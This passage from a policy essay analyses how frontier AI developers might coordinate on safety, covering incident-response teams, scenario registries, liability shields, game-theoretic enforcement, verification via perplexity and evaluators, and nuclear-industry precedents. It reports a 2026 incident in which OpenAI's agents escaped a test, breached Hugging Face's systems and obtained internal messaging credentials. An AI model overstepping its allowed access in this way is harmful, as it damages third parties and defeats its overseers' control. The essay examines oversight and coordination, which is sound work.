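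Uncertainty makes cooperation harder. Mengesha cites experiments in which groups had to contribute enough to avoid a simulated climate disaster. Cooperation collapsed when players did not know the exact threshold for disaster, even though they understood the stakes and would have preferred to cooperate. AI developers face similar uncertainty because they disagree about how much danger is too much and cannot tell how the others would respond.

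Mengesha looks for remedies in older arrangements. Countries have promised under the International Health Regulations to report certain disease outbreaks within a fixed time. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a common scale for nuclear events, so that countries don't have to argue over wording during an emergency. In the United States, designated agencies meet regularly with the companies that run power grids, water supplies and other essential services.

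A "Scenario Response Registry" for AI would collect plans for responding to possible crises. An independent panel would write the scenarios. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file an if-then plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. A public authority would compare the plans and point out gaps. A company with a good plan could get lighter regulation or access to public computing power, and a company that failed to carry out its plan could forfeit a bond.

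The events of 2026 support some of these remedies more strongly than others.

OpenAI's staff traced the alarm on 27 June to the company's agents and let the test continue. Under the 30-minute rule OpenAI later adopted, they would have had to pause the test if they had classed the alarm as severe, because they could not have called it false. This is the strongest case for committing in advance, though staff might not have classed the alarm as severe.

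**Shared protocols.** OpenAI concluded that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incidents. A common incident scale could have helped its teams see in July that they were dealing with more than a faulty package service. It would also have helped Hugging Face describe the attack to developers.

OpenAI and Hugging Face spoke on 17 July without discovering that they were investigating the same events. The right technical staff might have met sooner in a regular forum that included both companies. The Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement covers only its six members, which do not include Hugging Face.

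**If-then plans.** Anthropic decided to review its tests after reading about OpenAI's. If every developer had promised to search its own records within a week of an escape at another company, they would all have started by 28 July. The registry would also have shown in advance which companies had not made that promise.

Mengesha acknowledges that companies might register impressive plans that they could not or would not carry out, and that others might rely on those plans. A plan can also weaken safety. Anthropic's policy, for example, allows it to lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a danger threshold without them. If several companies filed plans like that, one careless developer could lead them all to lower their safeguards.

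Plans in which rivals promise to stop work whenever one of them does would also raise the same competition-law problem as a coordinated pause. Companies could reduce this problem by filing their plans separately with a public authority, without bargaining over them. Mengesha thinks the registry need not wait for a global agreement and suggests starting with a few willing companies, a set of scenarios, someone to review the plans, and regular exercises.

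### Emergency response teams

The internet went through a similar shock in November 1988, when a program written by Robert Morris, a graduate student, spread out of control and disabled thousands of computers. His friend posted an anonymous message explaining how to stop it, but the message took more than a day to get through because many sites had disconnected themselves for protection.

Within weeks of the 1988 Morris worm, the US Defense Department's research agency set up the first computer emergency response team, at Carnegie Mellon University. The team gave people somewhere to report attacks, put researchers in touch with software makers and sent out advice. Other countries and companies set up their own teams. After another outbreak in 1989 showed how badly these teams worked together, the teams founded the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), which now has more than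 700 members.

These teams usually have no power to punish anyone or shut anything down. People call them because they are competent and discreet and already know whom to contact. An AI response team could start the same way, with a few engineers on duty at all hours, contact details for every developer and major host, and permission to compare confidential evidence. It could be part of an existing team, which would follow the Frontier Model Forum's advice to build on what organisations already use for other incidents.

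Existing teams spread news of AI incidents, but they depend on what companies publish. On 21 July, five days after Hugging Face disclosed its incident, ThaiCERT's *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* (2026) passed on the company's warning to readers in Thailand. OpenAI admitted its role the same day. A team that also received confidential reports from developers could have warned people sooner and told them more.

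The best size for a coalition depends on the step of the response. A large membership helps with finding the source of an attack and reaching victims, but a small group is better for examining a developer's transcripts because each extra reader adds to the risk of a leak. A permanent team can do both by keeping a wide list of contacts and choosing a few people for each investigation.

### Joint exercises

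Practising a response plan can reveal its flaws. In June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had more than 50 experts from government and industry practise responding to an attack on an AI system. It ran a second exercise that September and then published a guide to working together. The scenarios dealt mainly with people attacking AI systems, so developers also need to practise for attacks by their own agents.

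The July breach would make a useful basis for an exercise. The organisers could secretly choose one developer as the source of an attack and give a hosting company some traces of it. They would measure how long it took to find that developer, stop its agents and reach everyone affected. They could also start the exercise on a Saturday and add a false trail pointing to another developer.

Participants should also practise without their normal means of communication. During the real attack, the agents obtained credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging service, so staff could not assume their discussions were private. Morris's friend had a different problem in 1988, but the remedy is the same. Responders need a separate channel that they have set up and tested beforehand, even if it is only a list of telephone numbers.

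An exercise is useful to a coalition mainly for the failures it exposes, such as a wrong phone number, a manager who thought someone else could stop the test, or a lawyer who needed two days to approve a call. Members may hide such failures if they expect the results to become public. The organisers could publish the common problems and response times without naming companies, then repeat the exercise to see whether the times improve.

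### The fear of liability

A developer that reports an accident may be giving evidence to people who want to sue or prosecute it. After OpenAI reported the breach, Schneier asked why nobody was charging the company under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and compared the breach with Morris's program. In *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, The Record expected questions about liability and disclosure standards. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

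Morris was convicted under that act in 1990. An appeals court held that prosecutors had to prove he meant to gain access without permission, but not that he meant to cause damage. The law is harder to apply to OpenAI's case because no person appears to have intended the access. The weeks of missed warnings could matter a great deal in a civil negligence claim, which would not require intent.

The Frontier Model Forum warns that sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. Lawyers can also delay sharing. OpenAI's outside investigators, including CrowdStrike, were assisting its lawyers. This common arrangement can help keep findings out of court, but it can also discourage investigators from writing down or sharing their conclusions. OpenAI still published a long and often unflattering report.

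Complete immunity would go too far, because fear of liability is also one of the reasons companies try to prevent accidents. A better rule would protect a company's warning but leave the company liable for its conduct. US law already does something similar for air accidents by barring the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions from evidence in suits for damages. Victims can still sue, but they must prove their case with other evidence.

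Lawmakers could give similar protection to notices that an AI developer sends within, say, 48 hours of discovering an incident. Courts could still consider the original records, and the protection would lapse if the developer had hidden important facts. Regulators could also reduce penalties for companies that report early. These measures would give developers a reason to report an incident before they knew its cause, when a report would be most useful to everyone else.

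## Keeping members to what they promised

Legal protection may persuade a developer to report an accident, but it gives no member a reason to keep paying, testing and sharing. Most of the promises developers have made to one another are not enforceable contracts. A coalition therefore depends largely on its members expecting to need one another again.

### How repeated dealing can replace a court

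In the earlier example, five developers each decide whether to put $100 million into a shared programme, and each does better by staying out, whatever the others do. Now suppose they face the same choice every six months and follow the rule that everyone pays until somebody fails to, and after that nobody pays again.

A developer that keeps its word nets $50 million a round. One that stays out while the other four pay nets $120 million once and nothing afterwards. Let *δ* be the value a developer puts today on a dollar it will receive in the next round. Keeping its word is then worth, in millions of dollars,

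50 + 50*δ* + 50*δ*² + … = 50 / (1 − *δ*)

This reaches 120 when *δ* is about 0.58, so cooperation can last if every developer values the next round at least 58% as much as the present one.

Slow monitoring makes cheating more attractive. If the other members take three rounds to notice, the cheat collects $120 million three times. *δ*³, rather than *δ*, then has to reach 0.58, which means the developers must value each round at no less than 84% of the one before. The table also gives the figures for a coalition of ten, assuming that each dollar still returns 30 cents to every member.

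| Rounds before the others notice | Value five developers must put on the next round | Value ten developers must put on it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 26% |
| 2 | 76% | 51% |
| 3 | 84% | 64% |
| 6 | 91% | 80% |

Members of a group of ten have more to lose from its collapse than members of a group of five, so the larger group is easier to hold together if both detect cheating equally fast. But ten members who take three rounds to detect cheating need more patience than five who detect it after one. Four rivals are easier to watch than nine, so the larger group may not be easier to hold together in practice.

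Ordinary impatience is not much of a threat to cooperation. A company that discounts the future by 10% a year values a round six months away at about 95% of the present one, which exceeds every figure in the table. Doubt that there will be a next round is a greater threat. If the company sees a 20% chance in each round that somebody's lead will decide the race, the 95% falls to 76%. At that level, cooperation survives if the others notice cheating after one round, but not if they need three. With a three-round delay, a 13% chance of a decisive lead is enough to end cooperation.

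The same belief makes cheating more tempting. Suppose the money and staff a developer saves by staying out give it a 10% chance of a decisive lead worth $2 billion. That adds $200 million to the gain from cheating, which raises the required value from 58% to 84% even if nothing else changes.

The rule itself is also flawed, because the other four developers would still net $20 million each by carrying on after one drops out. Their threat to stop for ever is therefore not believable. Shutting the deserter out of the results is a better threat. The deserter still gets nothing, but the four who kept their word lose $30 million each a round instead of $50 million. This works only for benefits that the coalition can withhold, such as test suites and warnings.

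If members are patient, temporary exclusion can be enough to deter cheating, which matters because monitors make mistakes. A developer that values each round at 90% of the one before gains $70 million by cheating once, but loses about $86 million if the others notice after one round and exclude it for two.

### Finding out who is keeping to the deal

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI wrote that it was increasingly making consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories were working to comparable standards. A developer in that position can miss cheating, or stop cooperating because it wrongly believes another developer has cheated.

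Everybody can see when a company releases a model, but training and internal use are much harder to track. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's September essay and added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. A company could do that while still rapidly improving its internal models.

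OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, has suggested perplexity as a common measure. It measures how poorly a model predicts text, so a lower score is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he published OpenAI's internal figures even though they show competitors where the company stands. If every developer did this, the others could tell from a sudden drop in one developer's score that it had pulled ahead.

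Perplexity is not ready to be used to hold developers to a limit. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports an objection from Microsoft's AI chief that different laboratories' scores are not directly comparable. Pachocki also set no first limit and no date. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* adds that outsiders cannot check OpenAI's scores, because they come from its internal code, and that perplexity does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. An outside tester could make the scores comparable and checkable by running every model on the same secret text, provided the developers gave it access to the models' predictions.

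### The record so far

Audits of voluntary commitments rely mostly on what companies publish. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, scores the public conduct of 16 companies against a detailed rubric based on eight promises that companies had made to the Biden administration. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 52%. On the promise to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

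A zero means the company disclosed nothing that earned credit. It may still have good security, and it has sound reasons not to describe its defences in detail. But a rival can't tell from the zero whether the company kept its promise.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling and colleagues, 2025) graded the promises in the frameworks that 12 companies had published after the Seoul summit, using 65 criteria drawn from other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Most of the companies had not said what level of capability would make them pause. The 2026 study of voluntary commitments also failed them on accountability.

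Disputes over individual releases have been slow and inconclusive. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety report weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments, an accusation the company disputed.

Members need to agree on what a promise means before they can agree on whether somebody has broken it. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for a model with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI answered that the framework required them only if the model could also work by itself for long periods.

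### Anthropic's pause becomes conditional

From 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Under a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

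Anthropic argued that a pause by one careful developer could leave the world less safe, because the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It replaced the old commitment with published safety goals and risk reports. Gan's race model gives the argument some support, because in the model one laboratory's restraint achieved far less than a common rule.

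The newsletter Transformer headlined its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*. As critics read it, the promise now applies only when it is easy to keep. A developer far ahead can wait without losing its lead, but one with a rival close behind has the most reason to cut corners, and the policy lets it continue. Rivals that had counted on Anthropic to stop also have less reason to stop themselves.

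Karnofsky (2024) had already argued in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* for revising such commitments often. Karnofsky, who has since joined Anthropic, compared them to early versions of a product, which a company tries out and improves as it learns. He urged critics to focus less on missing rigour and more on how often companies revise the commitments and whether they resolve open questions. His argument supports rewriting a poor test much better than it supports relaxing a promise because a competitor might overtake the company.

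A conditional promise can help or hurt, depending on what the developer promises to do. A promise to stop if a rival stops, with a way for the rival to check, gives the rival a reason to stop, but a promise to carry on if the rival does gives it none. However, the promise to stop raises a competition-law problem, because competitors would be coordinating a pause.

### What the letter and the essays ask for

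In July 2026 employees of the frontier developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories wrote that the world lacks the tools to deliberately pace progress across the whole frontier, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. Fortune (2026) calls the wording careful and slightly vague. A copy of the list of signatories made on 28 July had 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026).

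Some signatories wanted more than tools. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said survival required coordination to slow down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Amodei's two essays took up the letter's phrase and divided the work between companies and governments. The table sets them beside OpenAI's statement.

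| Text | What it asks of rivals | What it asks of government |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, September 2026 | Admit embedded evaluators; agree common safety standards and limits on unchecked progress | Require evaluators everywhere; support coordination that the law makes difficult; seek agreement with China while keeping export controls |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Take similar first steps without waiting for a law | Pass a law with mandatory assessments, tests, evaluators and speed limits |
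| OpenAI, November 2026 | Agree on capability limits that can rise over time; prove safeguards before crossing each threshold | No specific role |

In September Amodei called embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pace, and compared them with the supervisors regulators place inside banks. The evaluators would check training as well as finished models. According to 24 Chasa's *Шефът на "Антропик"*, he also wanted them to publish their main findings on risks, incidents and the access they had received, without editing by the company.

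The companies have found it hard to give evaluators the employee-like access they promised. Both later sought control over what evaluators could publish. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi credits them with letting evaluators in, but says the need to protect trade secrets has kept them from giving full access.

In September, Amodei wrote that companies should voluntarily set standards together while laws were pending, The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. By November he put much more weight on legislation, which would require companies to assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that regulators could block internal training as well as commercial releases. States could set stricter rules than the federal law, and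 companies that complied with the federal law could still be sued.

A law like this would bind even developers that lack the patience the repeated game requires. A developer that expected to win the race in the next round would still have to obey, provided inspectors could see its training and officials were willing to stop it.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions Amodei's role. Karpf agrees that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom but points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell its shares when Amodei called for restraint. Representative Greg Casar thinks the slowdown Amodei proposes is too little. Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

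### What Anthropic and OpenAI have done alone

Anthropic announced on 30 November that it would postpone pre-training for at least six weeks. The company said no incident had prompted the delay, and it would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its safety work by January. Mathur reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from teams that train and run models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. It had also fixed over 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems and built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

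Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. It looks smaller relative to Anthropic's own speed. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Losing six weeks in a year would cut that to about 1.8 times. The actual cut is smaller because Anthropic has continued smaller-scale research that offsets part of the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

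According to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, OpenAI, which halted much of its training in September and published its perplexity figures, now also writes a safety case (a documented argument that the work will be safe) before any large reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable. Altman hopes other developers will do the same. OpenAI's November statement includes no delay or staff move like Anthropic's.

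Both companies also kept releasing frontier models after September, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November (Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол*). This broke no promise, because they had promised to pace their work, not to stop it. But a promise to "pace" is hard to break when neither company has said what speed would be too fast.

Anthropic's delay still matters. Its February policy did not require it to wait when a rival was close behind, but it waited anyway, at some cost. If OpenAI or Google DeepMind independently decides to delay in response, each company will have learned that one developer's restraint can prompt another's. Investors did not obviously punish Anthropic either. Its shares rose nearly 16% that day, though they were in their second week of trading and could have risen for many reasons.

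### How nuclear operators police one another

The US nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the best precedent for rivals, or near-rivals, holding one another to a standard. Every company that runs a US nuclear plant belongs to it. Roughly every two years, a team that includes engineers from other operators spends about two weeks at each plant, watching people work and checking records. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

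The public does not see the ratings, but INPO's leaders have disclosed them to the operators' chief executives at a closed annual meeting, where a bad score is embarrassing in front of peers. The ratings also affect what operators pay for property insurance from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, their mutual insurer, so a poorly run plant costs its operator more even before any accident. Because the insurer is a mutual, operators also have a financial interest in how carefully the others run their plants.

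Even this was not enough at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania. As Joseph Rees recounts in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), INPO criticised the plant for years with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, ordered it to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner a harsh letter blaming its senior management, and the company's two top executives soon left. The owner acted on INPO's criticism once the regulator had closed the plant and controlled when it could reopen.

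The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme began without inspections or sanctions of this kind. King and Lenox found in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that the programme's members were improving their environmental record more slowly than comparable non-members.

The AI industry lacks most of the conditions that made INPO work. Power companies in the 1980s mostly served their own territories, so an engineer from another operator could inspect a plant without learning how to win its customers. An OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic's training would see what Anthropic most wants to keep secret. No regulator can routinely close a laboratory for poor safety practice, although the government did use export controls against Fable 5. AI developers also have no mutual insurer that bases premiums on a common rating, and the technology changes too quickly for one set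 of standards to last.

The developers share the nuclear operators' fear that one company's disaster will bring restrictions on all. They could quickly copy the operators' private ratings and meeting of chief executives, using independent inspectors instead of a rival's staff. The link to insurance would take longer, and only a government can supply the power to shut something down.

### Choosing the sanction

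Cheating once in the five-developer example gains a developer $70 million, so a sanction has to cost it at least that much on average.

| Tool | How it discourages cheating | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional pledge | Members contribute only while the others do | Everyone may wait for someone else to start, or quarrel over whether the condition has been met |
| Deposit | The cheat forfeits money it has already handed over | Somebody must hold the money and prove the breach |
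| Published score | Customers, staff and investors can avoid the cheat | Companies can tailor their reports to the test |
| Loss of shared services | The cheat loses tests, warnings and computing power | A rich developer may not need them, and its users become less safe |
| Law | Officials can fine the cheat or block its models | Laws are slow to pass, and penalties may be too small |

Deposits are the easiest to calculate. A deposit of $70 million is enough if the other members always catch cheating after one round. It has to be $140 million if they have only a 50% chance of catching it, and $210 million if they always catch it but take three rounds. Deposits usefully supplement repeated dealing because they work even on a developer that doesn't care about the next round. But no practical deposit would deter a developer that expected to win the whole race by cheating.

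The trigger for a conditional pledge needs to be something outsiders can observe. OpenAI's charter promises to assist a rival that is close to AGI, and gives a typical trigger as "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Laboratories would be unlikely to agree on when that had happened. A much better trigger would be a report from a specified tester that a model has passed a specified test.

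Reputation works partly through hiring. Amodei says that when people join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This sanction takes little effort and needs no agreement between rivals. But thezvi suspects that some candidates praise the practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead the other companies about its importance.

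California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, already makes some promises legally binding. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The maximum fine is a small fraction of the $70 million gain in the example. Making promises binding can also encourage companies to promise less. According to thezvi, Anthropic wrote a framework for SB 53 separate from its own scaling policy.

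Members can respond to a minor breach by withdrawing shared services from the offender, except warnings about severe dangers. This penalty suits minor breaches because members can impose it quickly and reverse it. Only a law that provides for inspectors and the power to stop a training run looks strong enough to deter the most tempting breaches, especially secretly racing to take the lead.

### Early signs of breakdown

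Cooperation can weaken well before anyone openly leaves. These signs are worth watching for:

- A company rewrites a commitment shortly before a release that the old wording would have delayed.
- Dates and numbers disappear from a policy, and words such as "appropriate" take their place.
- Evaluators still work inside the company, but they wait longer for data, lose access to training or publish less.
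- A developer stops reporting a measure, such as perplexity, soon after the figures begin to move quickly.
- Staff who moved to safety work drift back to building models without an announcement.
- Executives defend their own lapses by pointing to a rival's.
- Members begin to talk as though the next model will settle the race.
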